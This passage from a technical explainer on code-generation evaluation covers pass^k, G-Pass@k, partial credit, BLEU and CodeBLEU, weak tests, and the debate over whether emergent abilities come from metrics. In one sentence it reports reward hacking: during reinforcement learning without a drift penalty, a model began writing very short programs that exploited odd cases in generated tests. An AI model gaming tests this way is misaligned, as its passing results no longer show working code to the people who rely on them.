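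OpenAI used a score of this type in 2024 to advertise the reliability of its o1 pro mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, a model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly in all four attempts. For Codeforces programming contests, each submission was the worst of four samples.

The spread of difficulty matters as much for pass^k as for pass@k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that by k = 10, pass@k is near 100% and pass^k is near zero. That is right for a task with a middling p, but not always for a benchmark whose tasks vary in difficulty. In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o's average success rate on retail tasks was about 61%. If p had been 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%. The measured value was about 25%, because the agent succeeded on some tasks nearly every time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that, when p varies,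 pass^k is at least as large as the average p raised to the power k. The paper recommends treating a large gap between these two values as a warning that repeated trials share some hidden source of variation.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports a real case like that of models A and B. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both had a pass^1 of 0.29, so a leaderboard of average scores would have shown them tied. Over eight attempts, GLM-5.2's score fell to 0.16 but stayed almost flat from the fourth attempt on, so it could do a core of tasks reliably. Kimi K3's score fell to 0.00.

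*One Success Isn't Reliability* found similar differences on its 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. The paper computed pass^20 with the plug-in shortcut, so these values are probably too high. For example, a task with 19 passes in 20 attempts contributes 0.36 under the shortcut but 0 under the unbiased formula.

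For code, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on every task in SWE-bench Verified. An agent pairs a model with software that lets it use tools. The table compares two of them:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

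The second agent scores 1.4 times as high as the first on pass@5, 1.8 times as high on pass@1, and 3.2 times as high on pass^5. If these were successive versions of one product, its developers could report their results accurately and still present the same improvement as modest or dramatic, depending on which metric they chose.

### Between one success and all successes

*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces G-Pass@k, a metric that ranges between pass@k and pass^k. It is the probability that at least τk of the k attempts are correct, where τ is a chosen threshold and τk is rounded up to a whole number. The metric becomes pass@k as τ approaches zero, because one correct attempt is then enough, and it becomes pass^k at τ = 1. The paper also defines mG-Pass@k, the average of the scores for thresholds between 0.5 and 1.

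On mathematics problems with k = 16, estimated from 48 runs, DeepSeek R1 scored 83.6% and QwQ-32B-Preview 74.9% when half the attempts had to be correct. When all 16 had to be correct, their scores fell to 69.5% and 40.1%, widening the gap from 8.7 to 29.4 percentage points.

Unlike pass@k, G-Pass@k makes progress look more sudden as the number of attempts grows. With τ fixed at 0.5, the score on one problem goes from 10% to 90% as p rises from about 0.32 to 0.62 at k = 16, and from about 0.43 to 0.56 at k = 100. As k grows, the share of correct attempts gets closer to p, so the curve approaches Cover@τ, a vertical step at p = τ.

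The next table shows what each metric measures on a problem and the range of p over which its score rises from 10% to 90%.

| Metric | Question | p at 10% | p at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@10,000 | Can the model ever solve it? | 0.00001 | 0.00023 |
| pass@100 | Can it solve it within 100 tries? | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| pass@1 | How often does it solve it? | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| G-Pass@16 with τ = 0.5 | Does it usually solve it? | 0.32 | 0.62 |
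| Cover@0.8 | Does it solve it at least four times in five? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| pass^10 | Does it solve it ten times out of ten? | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Pass^10 looks very abrupt here because p has to grow by only a quarter, from 79% to 99%. But the failure rate has to drop from 21% to 1%, about 20-fold. If each new model halves the failure rate, that takes more than four models, and pass^10 rises fairly gradually. Pass^k depends on failures much as pass@k depends on successes, so whether it jumps depends on how quickly models eliminate their last few errors.

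A measure of reliability can fall while a model improves. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success. The score is 1 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that gradually learns a task therefore becomes less consistent until p reaches 0.5, then more consistent again. Across 15 models released over 24 months, the researchers found that accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, an index that combines consistency with robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict failure. pass^k may still have risen over that period, because it increases when an agent goes from consistent failure to consistent success, while the consistency score is the same for both.

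## Partial credit for a program that fails some tests

Pass@k, pass^k and Cover@τ all count each program as a pass or a fail, so a program that fails one test in twenty scores the same as one that won't run. The share of tests passed separates the two, and it can change even when a model solves no problems, though it is less clear what such a change means.

### The share of tests passed and strict accuracy

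Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, reported both kinds of score. APPS has 10,000 Python problems from programming websites. Half of them form the test set, with an average of 21.2 tests per problem and three levels of difficulty: introductory, interview and competition. If the program for problem i passes t_i of its T_i tests, and there are N problems, then

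share of tests passed = (1/N) Σ t_i / T_i

Every problem has equal weight, however many tests it has, whereas strict accuracy counts only the problems with t_i = T_i. The researchers fine-tuned three models on APPS and got these results:

| Model | Tests passed, all problems | Strict accuracy, all problems | Tests passed, competition | Strict accuracy, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | 6.16% | 0.40% | 4.37% | 0.00% |
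| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 7.96% | 0.68% | 5.05% | 0.00% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 10.15% | 1.12% | 6.54% | 0.00% |

On competition problems, strict accuracy can't tell the models apart, while the share of tests passed rises with size.

Chen and colleagues left out the share of tests passed when they tested Codex on the APPS problems. In their account, the APPS paper reported it only to reduce variance, because the strict scores were so low. Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote the APPS paper, gave a slightly different reason, that strict accuracy might hide improvements while models were weak. They expected that later research might need only strict accuracy.

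The share of tests passed distinguishes the larger GPT-2 from GPT-Neo more clearly than strict accuracy does. Strict accuracy rises by 0.44 points from the first model to the second, which is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the two models' results as independent. The share of tests passed rises by 2.19 points, or at least 3.8 standard errors. Its standard error is probably larger, but the gap between the models is larger by a greater factor.

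The share of tests passed and the share of problems solved can rank models differently. On interview problems, GPT-Neo passed more tests than the larger of the two GPT-2 models (9.85% to 9.11%) but solved fewer problems (0.57% to 0.70%). The difference in problems solved is about 17 against 21, so it could easily be chance. Both GPT-2 models also passed a larger share of tests on interview problems than on introductory ones, but solved a smaller share of the problems. This may also be chance, but we would expect the same result if the answers to the harder problems were easier to guess.

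Researchers still report both scores. *SpecCoder* (2026) and *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) give pass@1 and the share of tests passed, which they call AvgPassRatio. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) uses "pass rate" for the share of tests a generated class passes, though elsewhere the term means the share of sampled programs that pass every test.

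### Credit for programs that solve nothing

Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and the correct answer is "NO" in 10 of the 20 tests. A program that ignores its input and always prints "NO" passes those 10 tests and scores 50%. Another program that tests for primes correctly but prints "YES" and "NO" the wrong way round fails all 20 tests and scores 0%, though swapping the two words would fix it.

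An evaluator can partly correct for this by measuring how many tests a trivial program passes. If the best constant answer passes a share b of the tests, the evaluator can rescore a program that passes a share s as (s − b)/(1 − b). When b is 50%, the constant program gets 0 and a program that passes 75% of the tests gets 50%. The inverted program gets −100%, so the correction doesn't help with near misses of that kind.

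The free credit also depends on how questions are grouped into tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest problem called Backspace, which asks whether one string can be turned into another by pressing backspace in place of some letters. Its example test contains four questions with the answers YES, NO, NO and YES. A program that always prints "NO" gets two of them right but fails the test, so it scores zero. If each question were a separate test, it would score 50%.

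AlphaCode was a system for solving contest problems. To stop constant programs, which give the same output for every input, from succeeding, its developers kept only evaluation problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different expected outputs. No constant program can pass every test on these problems, so strict accuracy is fully protected. The filter protects a graded score much less, because a constant program could still pass four tests out of five.

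Partial credit also rewards the ability to write code that runs. About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory APPS problems had syntax errors, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. A program that won't run can't pass any tests, even by luck, so some of the gap between the two models' graded scores must reflect syntax alone. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) explicitly includes this kind of credit in a training reward. A program gets 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. This is a sensible way to train a model that often prints nothing, but as a measure of correctness it would be badly inflated, because a program that always printed "hello" would score 0.6.

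### Why tests fail together

If test outcomes were independent, a modest gain on single tests would produce a large jump in strict accuracy. Suppose a problem has eight tests and a model's program passes each with probability 0.7. The program would then pass all eight with probability 0.7^8, or 5.8%. At 0.9 per test, the figure would be 43%.

All eight tests run the same program, so their results may not be independent. A model that writes a correct program 70% of the time and one with a syntax error the other 30% passes each test with probability 0.7, and its strict success rate is 70%. A model whose programs always fail two or three of the eight tests could also average 0.7, but its strict success rate would be zero. An average of 0.7 is therefore compatible with any strict success rate from 0 to 70%, and the 5.8% calculated by assuming independence (0.7^8) is only one possibility.

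The APPS results show how far off the formula can be. GPT-Neo passed 10.15% of tests. If it passed each test independently at that rate, it would pass all 21 tests on a problem with a probability of about 10^−21, but its measured strict success rate was 1.12%. Much of the gap arises because some problems are far easier than others, but tests for the same problem are also highly redundant. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+ and a smaller version with 47 times fewer tests, roughly 16 per problem instead of 764, that was about as good at catching wrong programs. If tests were independent and a program passed each with probability 0.999, it would pass all 764 tests 47% of the time and all 16 more than 98% of the time, so the smaller set would miss most of the failures.

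Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, examined programs that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote during training, in groups of 16 per problem. They excluded groups in which every program had the same score. In the remaining groups, 47.2% of programs passed some tests but not all, so the graded score carried information that a pass/fail score would have lost, even though the two are correlated.

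*ACES* (2026), a method for ranking programs with model-written tests, uses a weaker form of the independence assumption, in which test outcomes are independent once we know whether the program is correct. This accounts for the difference between correct and incorrect programs, but not for patterns in how incorrect programs fail. A program that is too slow will fail most tests with large inputs, and one that mishandles repeated values will fail most tests that include them. The program's score then depends on how many tests of that kind the suite happens to contain.

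### Similarity to a reference solution

An evaluator can also give partial credit without running the program, by comparing its text with a known solution, called the reference. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, does this with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The evaluator counts how many n-grams in the model's program also occur in the reference, counting each at most as many times as it appears there. Dividing this count by the total number of n-grams in the model's program gives a precision. BLEU is the geometric mean of the precisions for lengths one to four, with a penalty for programs shorter than the reference.

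Suppose the reference is `return a + b` and a model writes `return a - b`. Three of its four tokens match, and so does one of its three pairs of adjacent tokens, "return a". If we count only single tokens and pairs, to keep the example short, the score is the square root of 3/4 × 1/3, or 0.5. Another model writes `return sum((a, b))`, which is correct. Three of its nine tokens match but none of its eight pairs do, so it scores 0.

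Edit distance is the number of tokens we must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It also ranks the wrong program higher here, since that program is one edit from the reference and the correct one is six edits away. It makes more sense for arithmetic, where each question has only one right answer.

*CodeBLEU* (2020) tries to take account of the structure of code with a weighted sum:

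CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weighted + γ·Match_syntax + δ·Match_dataflow.

The second part is an n-gram match that weights language keywords differently from other tokens. The third is the share of subtrees in the reference program's syntax tree that also occur in the syntax tree of the model's program. The fourth compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. It renames the variables in order of appearance so that naming doesn't matter, then computes the share of the reference's links that also appear in the model's program. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of how well such metrics evaluate generated code, gives the syntax and data-flow parts a weight of 0.4 each.

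*CodeBLEU* presents the data-flow match as a measure of logical correctness, but the match can miss simple errors. If the reference contains `c = a + b` and the model incorrectly writes `c = a - b`, the data-flow match is still perfect, because `c` gets its value from `a` and `b` in both programs.

Chen and colleagues computed the BLEU score of every program that Codex-12B had sampled for HumanEval, then plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately for four randomly chosen problems. The distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean that more programs work. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, found similar overlap on two problems in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Six problems is a small sample, but the cause is general, since a program can be written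 in many ways and a single character can make it fail.

Averages over whole benchmarks can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues compared each generated program with every human solution they had and kept the highest BLEU score, which should help programs that take an unusual but valid approach. GPT-Neo still averaged a higher BLEU on competition problems (29.3), none of which it solved, than on introductory problems (27.1). The smallest GPT-2 model had a higher average BLEU than GPT-Neo on both interview and competition problems.

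CodeBLEU is still used to monitor training. In *CodeForge-MA*, Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code in six languages. They found pass@1 hard to read early in training because each result is all or nothing, so they also tracked CodeBLEU as a smooth sign of whether training was stable. They never used it to choose between models, and the training reward was the share of tests passed. The models ranked in the same order by CodeBLEU as by the main correctness score, among both the small models and the large ones. This gives some support to their use of CodeBLEU, though most of the models differed clearly in ability.

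### Weak tests

Besides HumanEval, researchers have also added tests to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) reports an average of 105 tests per problem in the expanded version, compared with 3 in the original. Adding tests can only lower strict accuracy or leave it unchanged, because a program that failed before still fails.

Adding tests can raise or lower a program's graded score even when the program hasn't changed. Suppose a sorting program mishandles repeated values. If two of its eight tests contain repeats, it scores 75%. Eight more tests with repeats would lower its score to 6 out of 16, or 37.5%, while eight more without repeats would raise it to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. Its strict score is zero in all three cases. Graded scores from two versions of a benchmark are therefore not comparable, even for the same model, because a change in the score may reflect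 only a change in the mix of tests.

Weak tests also give full credit to some wrong programs. For each of several datasets, Li, Choi and colleagues took 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand. The share of false passes was 60% for APPS, 30% for HumanEval and 62% for the raw version of their own dataset, CodeContests. They then made new test inputs by altering existing ones, for instance by changing integers slightly or swapping characters, and kept an input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. Adding these tests and removing poorly tested problems cut false passes in CodeContests to 4%, but 46% of passing programs were still either wrong or too slow.

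These figures look far worse than the APPS paper's false-pass rate of under 1%, mostly because the denominators differ. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-Neo's passes on problems with only two tests and found that 8 of 12 were false. They then divided the 8 by all of the roughly 886 problems of this type, including those the model had failed. For someone who wants to know whether an apparent success is real, the relevant figure is 8 out of 12.

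Drawing more samples also gives wrong programs more chances to pass. The AlphaCode researchers drew up to a million programs per problem. If a model can't solve a problem but one in 1,000 of its programs passes the weak tests by accident, the measured pass@1000 will be about 63%. Sampled metrics are therefore especially prone to false passes on hard problems, where true successes are rare.

A model can learn to raise its graded score by exploiting weak tests. Gu and colleagues trained their model against automatically generated tests and added a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the model repeatedly began to write very short programs that exploited odd cases in the tests. Tests can also be wrong. *ACES* calls a test misleading if incorrect programs are more likely to pass it than correct ones, so including such tests in a graded score favours incorrect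 programs.

### Whether a higher partial score means a program is closer to correct

The practical argument for partial credit is that someone can repair a program that nearly works. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), which tests whether models can write formal conditions that a program's inputs and outputs must satisfy, makes this argument, suggesting that an answer passing 99% of tests is a better approximation than one passing 5%. That is often true, but the number of failed tests doesn't measure how much work the repair will take. For example, a function whose result is always too large by one fails every test, even though subtracting one would fix it.

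Li, Liu and colleagues ran the most direct check with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write programs that earn a high reward. The model writes 16 programs for each problem, and if only passing every test earns a reward, it learns nothing when all 16 fail. Partial credit gives it something to learn from in such cases, so it should help most on hard problems. The researchers trained three models on 3,521 problems, both with and without partial credit, and used two learning algorithms for one of the models.

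Partial credit sped up early learning in the main experiment, but the advantage faded. The model finished with a pass@1 of 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without it. Pass@16 was lower with partial credit, at 55.6% compared with 57.6%, and was also 1.7 to 2.3 points lower in the other three comparisons. Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards partway through training gave about the same result as using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. By the end, the two versions of the main model also solved nearly the same training problems, with 97% agreement.

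To find out why, the researchers examined 392 problems for which all 16 programs were wrong but a stronger model could supply a correct one. A training step based on partial credit barely changed the model's probability of writing the correct program, because some programs in a group raised that probability and others lowered it. The researchers then had the stronger model sort the failures into near misses, which needed only a small fix, and programs that used a different or unsuitable approach. Of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure, 116 (36.5%) had a program of the second kind that passed more tests than any near miss.

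One of their examples asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it time out. A program much closer to the right method scored lower because of a small logical error.

This is good evidence that partial credit often misorders individual programs. The exact rate is less certain, because a model assigned the labels by comparing each program with one correct solution, and a program that uses a different algorithm could be progress toward a different correct solution. Partial credit may also measure a model well even if it is a poor training reward, because errors in ranking single programs can partly cancel in an average over hundreds of problems. On APPS, average partial credit rose with strict accuracy across the three fine-tuned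 models. *AuPair* (2025), which improves code repair by showing models examples of past fixes, also found that the two scores followed consistent trends as it scaled up.

None of this shows that partial scores predict later success, since two scores can rise together without early values of the first predicting later values of the second. A better experiment would be to take problems that a small model never solves and check whether larger models first solve the ones on which the small model passed the most tests. The comparison would have to subtract the credit a program can earn by always returning the same answer, or it might only identify the problems that are easiest to guess. Neither *AuPair* nor the paper by Li, Liu and colleagues includes an experiment like this.

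Partial credit is easiest to defend when the tests check separate pieces of work. A class with ten methods, seven of which behave correctly, is plausibly 70% finished, and a programmer can use the seven. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) scores repairs to existing software similarly, giving 0.70 to a patch that fixes seven of ten failing tests but still counting the task as unresolved. When a short function implements a single algorithm, the tests mostly check the same idea repeatedly, so a 70% pass rate is a poor measure of how close the function is to being correct.

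For such functions, it can be more informative to report how programs fail. Gu and colleagues' small model produced code that compiled 78.4% of the time but had a pass@1 of only 31.0%, so most of its failures were errors of logic, not syntax. Chen and colleagues did not use the share of tests passed, but they did count Codex programs that ran out of time on some tests and gave no wrong answers. Treating these programs as correct raised pass@1000 on competition problems from 3.23% to 5.85%, so an extra 2.6% of the problems had at least one program that was too slow but otherwise apparently correct. This finding is much more specific than a higher average share of tests passed.

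## The argument that sudden gains come from the metric

Wei and colleagues listed dozens of emergent abilities and suspected that scoring without partial credit might explain some of the jumps. To check this, they took six tasks with sudden gains from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models. Besides the usual scores, they computed the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which require no long answer, and the researchers couldn't tell from the loss at what model size a score would begin to rise. They therefore considered the metric at best part of the explanation.

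In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the choice of metric could account for nearly all sudden gains. In the preprint, they stated that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities. In the published version, they are more careful, stating that the metric can explain the reported cases and adding that they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

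### From single tokens to whole answers

The argument starts from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate performance to model size, data or compute. A model's average loss per token usually falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss on a particular task does the same:

loss per token = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so that probability is q = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1.

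Now suppose the metric gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent,

accuracy ≈ q^L = exp(−L · (N/c)^α).

For an answer of 100 tokens, this gives:

| Probability of each token being right | Expected wrong tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column, L(1 − q), is roughly the edit distance between the model's answer and the right one. This distance falls steadily as the model improves, while accuracy jumps from near zero to a high level. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would have a 55% chance of getting every answer wrong.

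The formula closely resembles the approximation for pass@k, so accuracy also rises from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold change, in this case a decrease in the product of L and the loss per token. A longer answer delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis of model size. If the loss is inversely proportional to size (α = −1), the rise takes a 22-fold increase in parameters, but at α = −0.5 it takes about a 480-fold increase, which few people would call a jump. Multiplying token probabilities therefore produces a sudden gain only if the loss on the task also falls fast.

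Schaeffer and colleagues explain sudden gains on multiple-choice questions differently. The usual score is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% therefore raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. This answers Wei and colleagues' earlier objection about classification tasks, at least in principle. But the usual score, averaged over many such questions, would still rise gradually unless models passed 50% on most of them at about the same model size.

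A small test set can also exaggerate a jump because it is too coarse to measure small differences in performance, and so can a shortage of large models, which leaves only one or two points on the upper part of the curve.

### The tests on GPT-3 and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped suddenly as the models got larger, but the improvement looked smooth when the same outputs were scored by edit distance. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as q^L predicts.

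The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes this reading of the plots. It points out that several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the paper offers no error bounds or statistical test for its claim that the data match the model. It also questions whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. Conversely, if the right answer is 10000, an answer of 9999 is wrong by one but five edits away.

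That complaint is correct, but it weakens the argument only to a limited extent. Schaeffer and colleagues needed a measure that tracks the probability of each token, and edit distance roughly does so. But they can't conclude from edit distance that the models were getting steadily better at arithmetic, since a model can get more digits right without a better grasp of addition.

The survey also objects to the plot with extra test questions, which has a logarithmic accuracy axis. The curves look smooth on that axis, but for longer answers accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. That jump is sharp, as the survey suggests. But Wei and colleagues also defined emergence as unpredictable, and the small models' accuracy is measurable and grows with size, so a forecaster could extrapolate from it. The largest model was also 26 times the size of the next one, so the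 shape of the curve between them is unknown.

Most model outputs for BIG-Bench were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published scores. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an "emergence score", the difference between the best and worst results divided by the typical change in score from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent cases included only 4 metrics, and over 92% of the cases came from two of them, exact string match and the multiple-choice score described above.

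The 92% is less telling than it looks, because it has no base rate. If most tasks used those two metrics, most jumps would occur under them even if metrics made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, and that the jumps don't appear under the others. They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations will show a jump by luck. (The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

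The emergence score can't reliably separate a jump from ordinary growth when there are only a few models. According to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues counted only scores above 100, though the survey suggests that scores of 20 or more might qualify. Its example of a jump that the cutoff of 100 misses is four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score is 8.5, which is also below the survey's suggested cutoff of 20.

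A more direct test used LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available. LaMDA's sudden gains under the multiple-choice score disappeared under the Brier score, though by the survey's count this covered only three tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose by training small networks to compress and reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This proves that a metric can produce a jump, but not that the jumps in language models arose that way.

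### Whether the argument carries over to code

An addition problem has one right answer, so the probability of the right next digit is well defined, but a programming problem can be solved by many different programs. Suppose a model always writes correct programs but makes ten arbitrary choices in each, such as whether to call a variable `i` or `j`, choosing each option with probability one half. It will reproduce a particular reference solution on average once in 1,024 attempts, although its success probability p is 1. The loss on the reference solution therefore depends on arbitrary stylistic choices as well as errors, and it can fall simply because a model has learned the reference author's style.

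Counting a token as wrong only if no continuation could make the program correct might seem to repair the argument, but it wouldn't help us locate the errors. Under this definition, p would equal the product, over all steps, of the chance of avoiding a wrong token, given that the model had avoided one so far. But later code can nearly always fix earlier code, for instance by redefining a faulty function, so almost no single token would count as wrong.

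Token errors aren't independent either. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that independence and equal difficulty across tokens are both false in general, but they defend q^L as an approximation that resembles the published curves. In code, unequal difficulty makes a perfect program less likely than the formula predicts, and clustered errors make it more likely. For a 100-token program in which the average token is right 95% of the time, the formula gives 0.6%. If syntax nearly dictates 90 of the tokens (0.9999 each) and the other ten are real decisions that the model gets right half the time, the chance of a perfect program drops to 0.1%. If errors instead cluster, as failed tests do, the model might get everything right in 90% of its attempts and half the tokens wrong in the rest. The average is still 95%, but the chance of a perfect program is 90%.

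The argument works better if L counts decisions instead of tokens. When Chen and colleagues chained string operations, Codex's pass rate fell roughly geometrically with the number of operations, as the formula predicts. But they tested only one model on artificial tasks, so the result supports multiplying the success rates of each step, but not the premise that those rates rise smoothly with model size.

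Switching to a linear metric is the part of the argument that is hardest to apply to code generation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, gives the pass rate in code generation as an example of a measure with no straightforward alternative. The usual graded scores, such as edit distance, BLEU and the share of tests passed, aren't linear functions of the chance of success at each step.

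Schaeffer and colleagues' other remedy, more data, doesn't require replacing the metric. The success probability p is already continuous, because a small change in token probabilities causes only a small change in p. The measured score becomes discontinuous when an evaluator draws only one program or sets the temperature to 0. At temperature 0, a token that goes from 49% to 51% against a single rival can turn a program that always fails into one that always passes, the same kind of jump that occurs in the multiple-choice score. Drawing many programs at a higher temperature, as a method called PassUntil does, avoids this. It still requires a program to pass all the tests, which is the standard programmers care about, but it can't make a sudden rise in p gradual.

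### Thresholds in pretraining loss

The argument assumes that performance on a task improves smoothly once we choose the right measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks where this apparently isn't true. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on different amounts of text.

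Plotting the results against pretraining loss (the average loss on the training text) instead of model size showed that models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. These four were two multiple-choice exams (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

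Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option had the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this wasn't progress. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). Before the threshold, the models did no better than this. A model that confidently picks options at random scores worse than 0.75, and it can improve by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. The smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA could partly reflect the same effect, though nobody has shown this.

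This is good evidence against the claim that a continuous metric always removes the threshold. It's weaker evidence of a jump, because after the threshold the scores climbed gradually. The curve has a corner in it, not a step. Du and colleagues combine the corner with a scaling law for the loss, L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes and α is now positive. If the ability starts at a loss of η, then it starts at a model size of

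N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Anyone who knew η could therefore predict how large a model would have to be, but models on the flat part of the curve provide no information about η.

None of the 12 datasets involved writing code. The closest were the mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning and its final answer has to match exactly. Du and colleagues didn't rescore those with a continuous measure, so the success rate could be very low but growing in the flat part of those curves. The threshold value also depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so 2.2 doesn't apply to other families of models.

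The survey describes another case, in which researchers mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. Models learned the biographical facts abruptly above a certain size, and also above a certain share of biographies in the mix. Both transitions appeared in the loss itself. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics, and offers them as evidence of a real reorganisation inside the model. But those statistics include word length and vocabulary, which don't measure whether a model can do a task.

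### Different outcomes from different random seeds

Most scaling curves plot one trained model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. For one task, addition, they trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size.

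At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had failed, and few were in between. A curve through one model per size can therefore jump when it passes from a failed run to a successful one. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden or a nearly straight curve from the same task and training data by picking seeds.

They checked whether the two peaks came from requiring every digit to be right. They instead took the highest loss on any token of the correct answer and averaged it over the test problems, and the peaks remained. This measure is continuous, but one bad token still determines the result for a whole answer, so this check alone doesn't quite settle whether the metric caused the peaks.

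A second experiment used a more ordinary loss. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored close to zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero, while another reached 25%, the level of guessing, or better. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. In the 10% mixture, the distribution of MMLU loss across seeds also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), but the loss on the training text had one smooth peak.

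That contrast challenges the first premise of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because a smooth average loss over all text doesn't guarantee a smooth loss on a particular task. But the experiment also shows that the missing ability can be mundane, since the models that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. A code model could similarly fail every test by wrapping its programs in the wrong formatting.

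Zhao and colleagues also agree only partly with Wei and colleagues. In the addition task, the most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was at the smallest sizes, where success abruptly became possible at three layers, or at two attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) per layer, well before most runs succeeded. A developer who can afford only one large training run might therefore see a real jump in that run, even though the odds of success had been improving all along.

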